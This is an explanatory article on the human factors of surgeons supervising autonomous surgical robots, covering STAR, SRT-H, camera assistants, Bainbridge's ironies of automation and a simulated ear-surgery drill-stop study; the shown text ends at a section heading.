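# Surgeons supervising autonomous surgical robots: attention, takeover and loss of skill

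## What a supervising surgeon is asked to do

A surgical robot holds or moves instruments, a camera or a radiation source during an operation. Most move only when the surgeon moves them. A few perform part of the operation by themselves, such as hollowing out a bone for an implant, while a surgeon watches and stands ready to stop the machine or take over. Engineers call this supervised autonomy. Laboratories are trying to extend it to soft tissue, one bounded part of an operation (a subtask) at a time. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) describes autonomy as changing the surgeon's role from performer to supervisor. Research on automated factories and cockpits suggests that supervising is harder than it looks.

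### Who moves the instrument

Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, sort surgical robots into four modes by how much the machine depends on the surgeon. In teleoperation, which they call direct control, the surgeon sits at a console and controls every movement of the instruments. Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci system for keyhole surgery works this way. In shared control, the surgeon and the robot act on the same tool at the same time. With the Mako system for orthopaedic surgery, for instance, the surgeon guides the milling tool through the bone and the robot arm holds it back at the edge of the planned cut.

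In supervised autonomy, the robot makes the surgical movements itself. ROBODOC, another orthopaedic robot, mills the cavity for a knee implant following a plan its software generates from CT scans; the surgeon checks the plan beforehand and supervises the milling. In full autonomy, a machine would plan and carry out a whole operation with no surgeon involved, but Yip and Das knew of no such system. The closest medical equivalent is probably the implanted defibrillator, although it does not perform surgery. In *Surgery 4.0*, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) count it as fully autonomous "in all but name" because it senses the heart's rhythm and acts on it for years without a clinician.

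Surgeons still control most robotic operations in hospitals. They used the da Vinci system in over 2.6 million procedures in 2024, and these procedures require complete human control (Hari, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *STITCH 2.0*). In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) identified 49 surgical robots in US Food and Drug Administration records from 2015 to 2023. Forty-two of them (86%) worked under the surgeon's continuous control. Four could execute preprogrammed actions for a particular task. The three most autonomous could also generate a plan for the individual patient: one mills bone, one positions the needle guide for prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles. Such rankings are partly subjective. Gumbs and colleagues place bone-milling robots a level higher, alongside laser eye surgery, but they too describe most robotic surgery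 as manipulation at a distance.

The bone-milling robots follow a fixed plan on tissue that does not change shape. Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery*, call this behaviour automatic and reserve "autonomous" for a robot that changes its plan as events unfold. A surgeon who has approved a milling plan can check the cut against it. But bowel shifts and stretches while a robot sews it, so the plan has to change during the operation, and the surgeon has to judge the robot's work against a changing standard.

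### Following one stitch

A supervising surgeon watches the robot, detects deviations, decides whether to intervene, and acts. For example, *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot called STAR (Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot) that sewed together the cut ends of the bowel in four live pigs. Software measures the bowel in three dimensions and generates suture plans, and the operator picks one. For each stitch, the robot moves its sewing tool to the planned point, the operator approves the firing of the needle, and an assistant clears the loose thread before the robot pulls the stitch tight. The cameras then image the bowel again. If the tissue has moved more than 3 mm from the plan, the software prompts the operator to start a new plan.

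The operator watches all this on a flat camera view, which the team considered sufficient because the robot relied on its own three-dimensional measurements. But a flat view shows depth poorly, and STAR's errors in tests on artificial bowel included shallow bites into the tissue. The work is also slow. STAR took 62 minutes on average to join the bowel, against about 26 for the one comparison operation that a surgeon did by hand. Hari and colleagues' robot, which sews a training pad with research versions of da Vinci arms, needed 99 seconds for a stitch that takes a surgeon 5 to 10. A supervisor therefore spends much of the time waiting, and a person can look at a screen for a long time without taking in what is on it.

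STAR could not recognise a missed stitch, such as one where the needle passed through only one of the two layers of bowel, so the operator had to spot it. The faults were small, with position corrections in the pigs averaging just under 4 mm. Hari and colleagues sorted their own robot's failures into four kinds: the needle sat at the wrong angle to the wound; the thread tangled or stayed slack; the needle missed the pad or lodged where the gripper could not pull it out; or the gripper closed on nothing. A supervisor can easily notice an empty gripper but may mistake a slack stitch for a finished one.

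Errors are hard to detect even when people are looking for them. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, describe their earlier experiments on robotic spine surgery, in which people judged from images how well a system had aligned a scan with the patient. Participants could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough for a surgeon to depend on the check.

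When surgeons notice something odd, they have to decide whether it matters. Stepping in for every small irregularity loses the benefits of using the robot, but waiting risks harm. In trials by Hari and colleagues, the human supervisor intervened only when the robot appeared unable to recover and go on to the next stage. That rule works on a training pad, but in a patient it would often mean intervening too late, because the needle may already have torn the tissue. The help was still very effective in the trials. The robot completed an average of 4.87 of six planned stitches alone, 5.53 with one human correction, and all six in each of 15 trials with two corrections.

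The last step is to act. This completes the takeover, which is the passage of control from the robot to a person, from the first sign of trouble to effective human action. How difficult it is to act depends on where the surgeon's hands are. STAR's operator shifted the tool by a few millimetres through a computer interface and repeated the stitch. A dropped needle is more awkward. Yip (2026) notes in *Reeling It In* that a robot trying to grasp a needle from the surface of tissue can pinch the tissue or make the needle jump. A surgeon who takes over at that moment faces the same problem. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), a surgeon sewed a practice wound while a robot managed the thread. Two rounds failed because the surgeon had to let go of the needle driver or forceps to correct the robot.

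In the pigs, the operator had to adjust 29 of STAR's 86 stitches manually, or about one in three, compared with about one in six on artificial bowel. The surgeon who sewed by hand also repositioned the needle for 9 of 21 stitches, so the need for correction does not by itself count against the robot. These counts include only faults that somebody noticed and corrected. The number of faults the operator overlooked would be more useful for judging supervision than any of these figures.

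### Terms from human-factors research

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, describe one way these steps go wrong as a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A surgeon supervising the stitch has it if she sees the needle, realises that it has caught only one layer, and foresees a leak. Even a surgeon who controls the robot herself can lose situation awareness, a worry that operating-room staff raised in *Team members’ reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery*.

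Workload is the mental and physical demand a task places on a person. Automation tends to shift it from one kind of work to another. Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante (2026) conclude in their review of the field, *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, that a machine can reduce visual and manual work while adding to the work of monitoring and coordination.

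Vigilance decrement means that people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine gave no warning. Either can lead a surgeon to overlook a faulty stitch, but a rest break helps a tired surgeon and does little for one who trusts the robot too much. The human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley treat both monitoring failures and biased decisions as possible results of relying too heavily on automation.

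The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have in understanding and resuming a task that a machine has been performing. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) studied one part of it in the laboratory in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve volunteers watched a simplified autopilot display for about 90 minutes and judged each significant change the autopilot made. The gaps between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds, and people reacted more slowly after longer gaps. The analysis accounted for how long each person had already been at the task, so tiredness alone does not explain the slowing. The experiment was small and did not involve surgery, but even its longest gaps were no longer than the time Hari and colleagues' robot needs for one stitch.

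Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Failure to acquire skill means that a trainee never learns a skill because a machine or another person performs the task. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "never-skilling", a term it traces to Berzin and Topol. *Flight rules for clinical AI* treats never-skilling as the more fundamental concern for younger clinicians. It is also harder to measure than deskilling, because a trainee who never learned to sew bowel, unlike an experienced surgeon, has no earlier results for researchers to use as a comparison.

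### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge connected most of these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before anyone built a robot like STAR. She wrote about chemical plants and power stations, with examples from the flight deck. The paper starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

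Taking over requires skill, and physical skill fades without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to move and when. An experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may therefore perform like an inexperienced one when something fails. If so, she will overcorrect and then struggle to tell whether the trouble on the display comes from the plant or from her own handling. Yet people usually take over because something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than routine operation. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people don't use it often.

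The operator also lacks an up-to-date understanding of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to step in within seconds has no time to do this.

Bainbridge also argued, based on Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments, that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

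She concludes that automation leaves people the rare, hard interventions and removes the practice that prepares them. The most successful systems, which seldom need help, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. STAR shows how this could happen. An earlier version, which sewed bowel in open surgery, placed 57.8% of its stitches without adjustment, and the later one managed 83% on artificial bowel. A supervisor who corrects stitches that often stays alert and in practice. If the robot needed help only once in a thousand stitches, patients would nearly always be better off, but the supervisor would be much less ready to step in when needed.

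Bainbridge proposed remedies including a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown where shutdown is simple and cheap. Surgery can copy the first two. Automatic shutdown suits surgery poorly, because a robot arm can stop at once while the patient goes on bleeding. An operation resembles her example of an aircraft in flight, which someone must stabilise before switching anything off. Surgeons today are better placed than her plant operators in one respect, because nearly all of them still operate by hand or by teleoperation on most days, so their skills need not fade soon. Bainbridge anticipated this situation, reporting a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

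### Why other procedures have to stand in

Very little evidence directly addresses whether her argument holds for surgeons. In 2021, Battaglia and colleagues found no study that measured how full or partial autonomy affects patients' outcomes. The experiments collected in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) took place in simulators, on artificial models or on tissue outside the body, and they mostly measured how long the task took and how hard the surgeon found it. According to *From the operating room to the cloud*, the evidence on robots that perform subtasks autonomously still comes mainly from preclinical work. That includes the Johns Hopkins robot that completed gallbladder removals in 2025. In *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, Nordqvist (2026) stresses that this robot worked on organs outside a living body. Engineers have measured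 their robots first, and Cho and colleagues say that the methods surgeons use to check such machines remain comparatively unexplored, although surgeons keep the legal responsibility for the result.

Three other kinds of procedure can fill part of the gap. One is image-guided navigation, in which software shows where an instrument is in relation to the patient's scans. As with supervised autonomy, the surgeon relies on output that may be wrong without looking wrong, so navigation is suitable for studying automation bias and error detection. But the surgeon holds the instrument, feels the tissue and can stop by keeping still, so researchers can learn little about takeover from it.

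Surgery with teleoperated robots involves machines, rooms and teams relevant to supervising an autonomous robot, and the surgeon spends long hours at a console away from the patient. This makes it useful for studying fatigue, communication and emergencies in which the team has to remove the robot. However, teleoperated robots don't act by themselves. A surgeon who controls every movement knows what the instruments were about to do, so results from teleoperation probably understate how disoriented a surgeon who was only watching would be.

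In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera, and software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The evidence here is much stronger because it includes randomised trials in patients, and researchers can study how doctors perform once the software is removed. However, the skill is mainly visual search. The doctor still steers the camera, and the software never touches the patient. Manfredi and colleagues similarly contrast colonoscopy, which combines steering with continuous visual diagnosis, with robotic surgery, which mostly involves carrying out physical tasks. When doctors who rely on the software get worse at spotting growths, this shows that reliance on a machine can erode a medical skill, but manual skills such as knot-tying may fade at a different rate or need a different kind of practice to maintain.

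## Supervising a gallbladder robot and autonomous camera assistants

The gallbladder robot from Johns Hopkins University, called SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer), operates on soft tissue by itself, which none of these substitutes involves. Its developers have described it in enough detail to work out what a supervising surgeon would have to do. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight pig gallbladders that were not used in its training. It completed the clipping and cutting steps on all eight without human intervention.

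To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon exposes the duct that drains bile from the organ and the artery that supplies it with blood. She closes each with clips, cuts it, and frees the gallbladder from the liver. Surgeons in the United States perform about 700,000 of these operations a year, according to the team's web page for *SRT-H* (2025). The robot performs only the clipping and cutting, so a person has to expose the duct and artery beforehand.

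### How SRT-H works

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the 17 tasks that make up the robot's part of the operation, along with the recordings used for training. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. On the left tube, usually the duct, it places three clips and makes one cut, and after each of these four actions it moves the instrument back to a starting position. It then does the same on the right tube, usually the artery. While the instrument is at its starting position, people load a new clip or exchange the clip applier for scissors.

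Two pieces of software, called policies, control the robot's arms. Every three seconds, the high-level policy processes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera that films the inside of the body. It then outputs the name of the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that marks whether the robot needs correcting. The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the task name if it is off. It combines those words with images from the endoscope and from two small cameras on the instruments to generate about two seconds of movement. The timings come from *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the paper.

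The team filmed three of the robot's self-corrections. In one, the clip applier approaches both tubes at once until a corrective instruction moves it to a single tube. In another, the applier overshoots its target, and in the third, the grasper misses the gallbladder. The robot recovers both times. According to ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*, the robot corrected itself six times per operation on average, which works out to about 48 corrections in the eight operations. The article's title overstates the robot's independence, since the robot did one part of the operation and people handled the clips and tools.

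Recovery matters because small failure rates add up over a long procedure. If a robot succeeded at each task 99% of the time and its failures were independent, it would get through all 17 tasks only about 84% of the time. The team therefore trained SRT-H on recordings that include about 13,200 normal demonstrations and 5,200 recoveries from mistakes. For each recovery, the person at the console deliberately put the instruments where an error would have left them, then demonstrated the correction.

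Hansen and colleagues report that two research assistants with no clinical role made the recordings SRT-H learned from, after a surgical resident had trained them. Axel Krieger, the study's senior author, gave a different account to the trade magazine Medical Design Briefs, saying that the robot learned from videos of expert surgeons. One of the assistants made about 94% of the recordings, so what SRT-H learned about recovering from errors mostly reflects the technique of one person who does not operate on patients. This may be good enough for placing clips on a prepared specimen, but a surgeon supervising the robot should not assume that it handles a difficulty the way a colleague would.

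### Correcting the robot in words

The instructions that pass between the two policies are ordinary phrases, so a person can replace an instruction by speaking. Krieger describes a robot that announces its next action, for example "I will now place the clip on the artery." The surgeon can agree, or redirect it with "No, clip the duct first." He argues that without such announcements, a surgeon would find it very hard to know what the robot was about to do.

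Medical Design Briefs mistakenly calls SRT-H "STAR", the name of the bowel-sewing robot, throughout the interview. The mistake matters because supervising the two robots is different work. STAR cannot continue without its operator's approval, so a distracted supervisor would delay it. SRT-H chooses its own next task and continues unless somebody objects, so if its supervisor were distracted, it would keep going at least until the next clip or tool change.

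People used the spoken corrections mainly during training. The team added them to the training data so the high-level policy would learn to produce similar corrections itself. Krieger says the robot no longer needed them by the time of the tests. The eight operations therefore show how well SRT-H works without anyone using the supervision interface. They don't measure how quickly a surgeon could form a useful correction, or how reliably the robot would follow it in the middle of a mistake.

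Speech probably suits corrections that can wait a few seconds better than urgent ones. A surgeon who hears that the robot is about to clip the artery has time to tell it to clip the duct first. If the clip is already closing on the wrong tube, a two-second sentence is too slow, and she needs a pedal or button that stops the arm at once.

The robot's own signals are also an imperfect guide for a supervisor. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives the high-level policy's accuracy as 97% for the next task, 95% for the correction flag and 70% for the corrective instruction, chosen from 18 kinds of movement. The policy updates the flag 20 times a minute, so if the same accuracy held throughout an operation, the flag would be wrong about once a minute. Most of these errors are presumably harmless, because a new decision follows three seconds later and all eight operations succeeded. But a surgeon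 who treated the flag as an alarm would get false alarms and, more seriously, sometimes no alarm when the clip applier was in the wrong place, which invites automation bias.

### What the eight operations left out

The experiment measured the robot's performance. It did not test whether a supervising surgeon would have noticed an error in time, or measure the workload of supervising. Every operation succeeded, so the supervisors had no failure to catch.

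The self-corrections could make supervision harder. A surgeon watching SRT-H would see it make and correct a small error about six times per operation. After a few dozen operations, she would reasonably have learned to wait when an instrument was misplaced. That habit would be dangerous if the robot failed to recover. A clip applier around both tubes does no harm until it closes, so a surgeon who waited might intervene too late.

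The team already has most of what it needs to study this. The recovery recordings begin with thousands of staged errors. Researchers could mix such errors into a supervised operation, leave some uncorrected, and time how long surgeons take to object. Hansen and colleagues suggest a related use, in which software would tell trainees when they had made an error and propose a simple correction.

Eight successes are also weak evidence of reliability. A robot that failed in 30% of operations would still complete eight in a row about 6% of the time. Krieger ranks reliability first among the remaining engineering problems and says a surgical system must work consistently across thousands of cases and varied anatomy.

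The specimens were easier to work on than a patient because they did not bleed or move with breathing. For the training recordings, the team held the gallbladder almost upright with a third robot arm, supported the tissue on a rack, kept the camera still and clamped the duct to keep bile from leaking. They also excluded about 10% of specimens because the anatomy was abnormal, for instance where the artery crossed the duct or branched. A supervising surgeon would be most useful in those cases, since the robot works on the left tube and then the right, which depends on there being two tubes that are easy to tell apart.

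The researchers made some tests harder by changing the robot's starting position and adding dye that looked like blood, and SRT-H still performed well, according to The Robot Report. The dye changed the colour of the tissue, but a bleeding artery can also cover the tube within seconds, leaving the surgeon little time to decide who should act.

SRT-H was also nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison, although its movements were shorter and smoother. A supervising surgeon would spend the extra time watching. For this comparison, the team altered the instruments so that they made the same movements without clipping or cutting, which let the surgeon work on the same specimens as the robot.

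Robots have since been tested on living animals, and this work suggests that surgeons have to do more of the job outside the laboratory. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a robot sharing control with a surgeon removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits. The surgeon had to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in. Software was supposed to recognise the phase from the camera image, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, a failure the researchers link to the change of endoscope. This figure is not directly comparable with SRT-H's 97%, because the operations and the measures differ. A surgeon who had come to rely on the robot to keep track of the operation would have been poorly prepared to identify the phases for it.

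In a November 2026 talk, Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins, showed a robot performing part of a gallbladder operation on a live pig, according to Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms before moving them* (2026). He argued that a machine with a fixed plan, such as those used in eye surgery and orthopaedics, needs evidence of accuracy and repeatability. In his view, a machine that selects its own next move also needs testing across the range of anatomy, events and operating rooms it may encounter, because one successful run shows only that the task is possible.

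Unberath builds a three-dimensional digital copy of an operating room from recordings, tries many variations of a task in it, and then moves the chosen software to a physical robot. His example was a humanoid robot that clears away bottles after an operation. The same approach could help with supervision, because surgeons could encounter rare robot failures far more often in simulation than in real operations. Such tests have to include the person as well as the software, because what happens when a robot gets stuck depends largely on who is watching it.

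### Camera and tissue-holding assistants

Some researchers would begin with easier tasks than clipping an artery. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (2026) describes camera control and tissue exposure as natural starting points for autonomy, because they relieve the surgeon of routine work without displacing her judgement. People have at least worked alongside assistants of this kind in experiments. The review *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* covers 32 studies of autonomous assistants, about 70% of which concerned the camera. In most of the teleoperation studies, the surgeon controlled her instruments from a console while the assistant performed a separate task.

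In one of the camera studies, ten people used a research version of the da Vinci robot to move small objects from place to place on an artificial model, while the camera changed its behaviour to suit each phase of the task. They finished in 24.67% less time and had a lower workload than with the standard set-up. A second camera system followed the instruments during work on animal tissue outside the body. It saved no time, but the instruments spent much less of the procedure out of view, and less experienced surgeons benefited most.

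Tissue-holding assistants gave similar results. In one experiment on an artificial model, the robot pulled the tissue taut while a person cut it. This was faster than when the person controlled everything, and the robot completed its part in every trial. Most cuts stayed within 5 mm of the intended path, which is accurate enough for a demonstration, but a 5 mm error is large next to a duct or an artery. A different assistant cleared blood with a suction tool, and its users reported lower workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire for rating how demanding a task was.

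One simulation in the review gives less support to the idea that autonomy should start with the supporting work. A person and a software system shared a task, with one controlling the grippers and the other an electric cutting tool. Collisions were less frequent when the software controlled the cutting tool, which was the more dangerous instrument and which participants rated as about twice as demanding to control. Participants used game controllers, so the result may not apply to surgeons, but it shows that a division of labour chosen for efficiency may leave the human with little practice at the critical task.

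The review summarises 19 studies of assistants in teleoperated surgery, and none of the summaries describes a failure that researchers staged to see how the surgeon would respond. Measurements of people are scarce across the field. The reviewers rejected 41 of the 96 papers they read in full because those papers did not report on human factors.

The workload results are hard to interpret without failures in the trials. A surgeon may report less effort because she no longer has to move the camera, as intended, or because she has stopped checking what it leaves out. A questionnaire after a trial without failures cannot distinguish these explanations, but a trial in which the camera drifted away from a bleeding vessel could.

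More recent systems make such a trial more urgent, because surgeons have less reason to check an assistant the longer it works well. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (2026) describes a camera assistant that worked through complete soft-tissue operations on living subjects. It gave better views than human assistance, and the reported workload was lower.

Other cameras still fail often. In *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026), a robot was tested on six kinds of instruction, ten times each, using an artificial model. It succeeded every time when told to focus, show an overview or stop. It found and followed an instrument tip in eight trials out of ten, and levelled a tilted picture in only five. When it did level the picture, it took 36 seconds on average, compared with under 10 for a human expert. The perfect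 record for stopping is encouraging, but ten trials are far too few to show that a command surgeons would use in an emergency is reliable.

A surgeon can easily notice most of these camera failures because she is still at the controls, planning her next movement, and a tilted or badly aimed picture gets in her way. SRT-H's supervisor would have no work of her own for a fault to disrupt, so she would probably notice faults less reliably than the good results with camera assistants suggest. If an autonomous camera were added to SRT-H, the machine would also control the view she needs to check its clips, and she could not correct a clip outside the picture.

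## An automatic drill stop in simulated ear surgery: awareness, workload and learning

Psychologists in Berlin and surgeons in Leipzig used a simpler machine than the camera studies did, but measured people more closely than most of them. Their "navigated control" system tracks a surgical drill and switches it off when it reaches a structure the surgeon must not cut. This reverses the roles in supervised autonomy, because the surgeon does all the drilling while the machine monitors and intervenes. The experiments therefore can't show how well a surgeon would catch a robot's mistake, but they do show how awareness, workload and learning are affected when a person shares a dangerous task with a machine that sometimes intervenes for no good reason.

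### The operation and the drill stop

Luz, Mueller and colleagues, in *Automation in Surgery*, tested the system on a simulated mastoidectomy, an operation to remove infected bone from behind the ear. The facial nerve, the lining of the brain and a large vein called the sigmoid sinus lie in or beside this bone. The surgeon has to drill far enough to remove the infected bone without injuring any of these structures.

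With older navigation systems, the surgeon holds a pointer at a spot and looks at a screen to see where it lies on the patient's scan. Navigated control instead tracks the drill continuously with a camera. Before the operation, someone marks on the scan a safe working space that excludes the critical structures. The computer stops the drill when it reaches the edge of that space or when the camera loses sight of it.

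The team recruited 17 advanced medical students and newly qualified doctors, none of whom had performed a mastoidectomy. It excluded three for technical problems or for taking more than three hours. The remaining 14 practised twice without the drill stop, then operated once with it and once without it on separate days, half of them starting with the drill stop. They worked on an artificial skull with replaceable bone modules, which were 3D-printed from patients' scans and contained sensors that recorded injuries. For the measured operations, the team used modules in which the vein was more exposed than in the practice sessions, to make a serious injury more likely.

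| Measure | Without drill stop | With drill stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that injured the vein | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Bone removed in excess | 1,793 mm³ | 464 mm³ |
| Bone wrongly left behind | 449 mm³ | 688 mm³ |
| Time for the operation | 64 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Overall workload (0 to 20) | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Frustration (0 to 20) | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| Reaction time to a tone | 1,039 ms | 1,151 ms |
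| Anatomy questions answered correctly (of 3) | 1.64 | 1.0 |

### Safer drilling, but more infected bone left behind

Three injuries without the drill stop and none with it are too few to establish whether the stop prevents injuries. If it made no difference, all three would still occur in the unassisted operations by chance one time in eight. The fourteen injury-free operations with the stop are also compatible with a true injury rate of up to about 19%.

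The volumes of bone are better evidence. Luz, Manzey and colleagues (2012), in *Einfluss einer Navigated Control-Unterstützung auf die Qualität des Operationsergebnisses*, scanned the drilled modules with a laser and compared each with the one an experienced surgeon had picked as the best. Excess drilling fell by about three quarters with the drill stop, a difference far too large and consistent to be explained by chance. The reference module was drilled with assistance, so one assisted result matched the standard by definition, but that accounts for very little of the difference.

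The same scans showed that participants left about 50% more infected bone when the drill stop was on, which in a patient would raise the risk of another infection. Even so, an experienced surgeon who rated the modules without knowing whether the stop had been on gave both sets nearly the same marks for overall quality.

Luz and colleagues suspect that the false stops were responsible. When the camera lost sight of the drill, the drill stopped just as it would at the edge of the safe space. Some participants probably concluded that they had reached the edge and did not remove the remaining bone. If so, this was a mild form of automation bias, since they could see the bone clearly through the microscope.

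The researchers still judge the system beneficial overall, because the 1,329 mm³ of excess drilling it prevented outweighed the 239 mm³ of extra bone it left behind. That comparison is doubtful, because removing too much bone beside the facial nerve does a different kind of harm from leaving too much in an infected cavity, and nobody followed patients to find out which was worse.

False stops probably also explain most of the extra 36 minutes. After each stop, participants had to look up from the microscope and study the navigation screen to find out why the drill had stopped. Similarly, if an autonomous robot paused whenever its cameras lost sight of the tissue, the supervising surgeon could have to work out each time whether the pause signalled danger or a blocked view. After enough blocked views, she might stop checking carefully.

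### Measuring awareness by freezing the task

The team measured situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which a researcher interrupts a task and asks the person about the situation at that moment. Participants turned away from the skull after the fourth of seven steps. They estimated how close the drill had been to six structures, listed the steps they had completed, answered three questions about that skull's anatomy, and estimated how much time they still needed.

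Three of the four scores were about the same with and without the drill stop. Participants' ranking of distances had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true ranking in both conditions, where 1 would be perfect, so they had only a rough idea of the drill's position. They did worse on the anatomy questions when the drill stop was on. Their mistakes were mostly about the brain lining and the vein, even though both directly affected where it was safe to drill.

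A surgeon who relies on an automatic stop might well pay less attention to what it protects, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference was significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which looked only for a decline. *Auswirkungen von Navigated-Control (NC) Systemen auf die Leistung* (Luz, Manzey and colleagues, 2011) reports a different test, in which the difference fell short of that threshold. With four independent scores, at least one would reach the threshold by chance about 19% of the time.

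The three unchanged scores are equally weak evidence that awareness was unharmed. An experiment that tests 14 people twice has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average change is at least about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the change between people. A moderate loss of awareness could easily have gone undetected.

SAGAT has other gaps that matter for supervision. The freeze came before the hardest part of the operation, when participants exposed the facial nerve. The answers depend on memory as well as awareness. None of the questions were about the machine, though a supervising surgeon would most need to know things such as whether it was tracking the drill correctly or why it had last stopped. Researchers also can't ethically interrupt a real operation to question the surgeon, so the method can be used only in simulation.

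### Three ways of measuring workload

People use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) to rate six things after a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Participants reported a higher overall workload with the drill stop, mainly because their frustration more than doubled. The other five ratings also rose, but none of those increases was statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons.

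The overall workload score is therefore hard to interpret without its component ratings. In *Mental workload during endoscopic sinus surgery is associated with surgeons’ skill levels* (Suzuki, Miyaji and colleagues, 2023), ten trainee surgeons repeated a simulated sinus operation several times. Their ratings for time pressure and effort fell and they felt more successful, but their ratings for mental and physical demand rose. The total did not change significantly, so a researcher who looked only at that would have concluded that training had no effect on workload.

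NASA-TLX also uses one set of ratings for a whole operation, so a participant who had 90 calm minutes and ten terrible ones beside the facial nerve can't report the difference. Memories of the last few minutes may affect how participants rate the rest.

The second method measured spare attention during the operation. A tone sounded about every 90 seconds, and participants pressed a foot pedal as quickly as they could. The more attention the drilling takes, the slower the response should be. Participants took 629 ms to respond when they had nothing else to do and over a second while drilling. The drill stop added 112 ms on average, and more in the later part of the operation, when false stops were especially common.

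A slow response shows that a person is occupied but not with what. Someone concentrating on the facial nerve and someone puzzling over a false stop would both press the pedal late. The method has a worse flaw for studying supervision, because a surgeon who had stopped watching the robot would have attention to spare and might respond to every tone immediately. Her good score would then hide the problem the researchers were looking for.

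The third method recorded heart rate, breathing and blood pressure. Here the drill stop seemed to help. Heart rate rose less with it, and blood pressure returned to its starting level during the second half of the assisted operation but climbed in the unassisted one as participants approached the facial nerve. A measure of the variation between heartbeats showed no difference. The breathing results are unclear because the team's published accounts conflict on which condition produced the steeper rise.

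Participants were more frustrated and distracted with the drill stop, but under less physical strain. The protection may have made a serious injury seem less likely, as the researchers suggest. But the stops also gave participants dozens of extra minutes and frequent pauses, either of which could lower the heart rate without making anyone feel safer. Heart rate is no easier to interpret in a supervisor, since a slow, steady pulse could come from well-founded confidence or from boredom.

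### Experienced surgeons and a less intrusive system

Novices might be unusually dependent on a protective device, so the team repeated the experiment with seven experienced ear, nose and throat surgeons. They also took longer with the drill stop, 34 minutes against 23, and found the work more demanding, while their bodies again showed less strain. The proportional delay was almost as large as the novices', so experience did little to reduce the disruption from the stops. Unlike the novices, the experienced surgeons received higher ratings for the quality of their results when they used the system. However, a sample of seven can reveal only very large effects, and an absence of injuries among seven surgeons would be almost no evidence of safety.

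A later experiment with 18 surgeons suggests that the way the system intervened caused these problems. The surgeons performed the operation with navigated control, with a less automated "distance control" system, and without navigation. Distance control supplied information and left the decision to stop to the surgeon. It had the same benefits for safety and physical strain as navigated control, but it added less time and workload and reduced situation awareness less.

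Luz, Strauss and Manzey (2017), in *Impact of image-guided surgery on surgeons' performance*, found a similar division in the published research between systems that only inform the surgeon and systems that intervene in the surgeon's decisions and actions. Both kinds improved safety. Systems that only inform also improved orientation, and seemed to shorten operations and reduce reported workload. Systems that intervene seemed to reduce physical strain, but could lengthen operations and raise reported workload. The evidence is not entirely consistent, even for systems that only inform. A 2020 review of sinus surgery, summarised in ENTtoday's *Understanding use of image guidance technology in endoscopic sinus surgery*, linked navigation to less mental demand, effort and frustration overall, but warned that it may burden less experienced surgeons. The review also noted a lack of studies large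 enough to settle such questions.

An autonomous robot goes beyond both groups because it carries out the action itself, but the comparison is still useful for designing the supervisor's tools. A display showing how close the robot's instrument was to an artery would inform the surgeon, while an automatic stop near the artery would intervene in the robot's work rather than hers. The stop might irritate her less than navigated control, since it would not interrupt a tool in her own hand, but she would still have to find out why the robot had stopped and decide what to do next.

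### What 213 German surgeons reported

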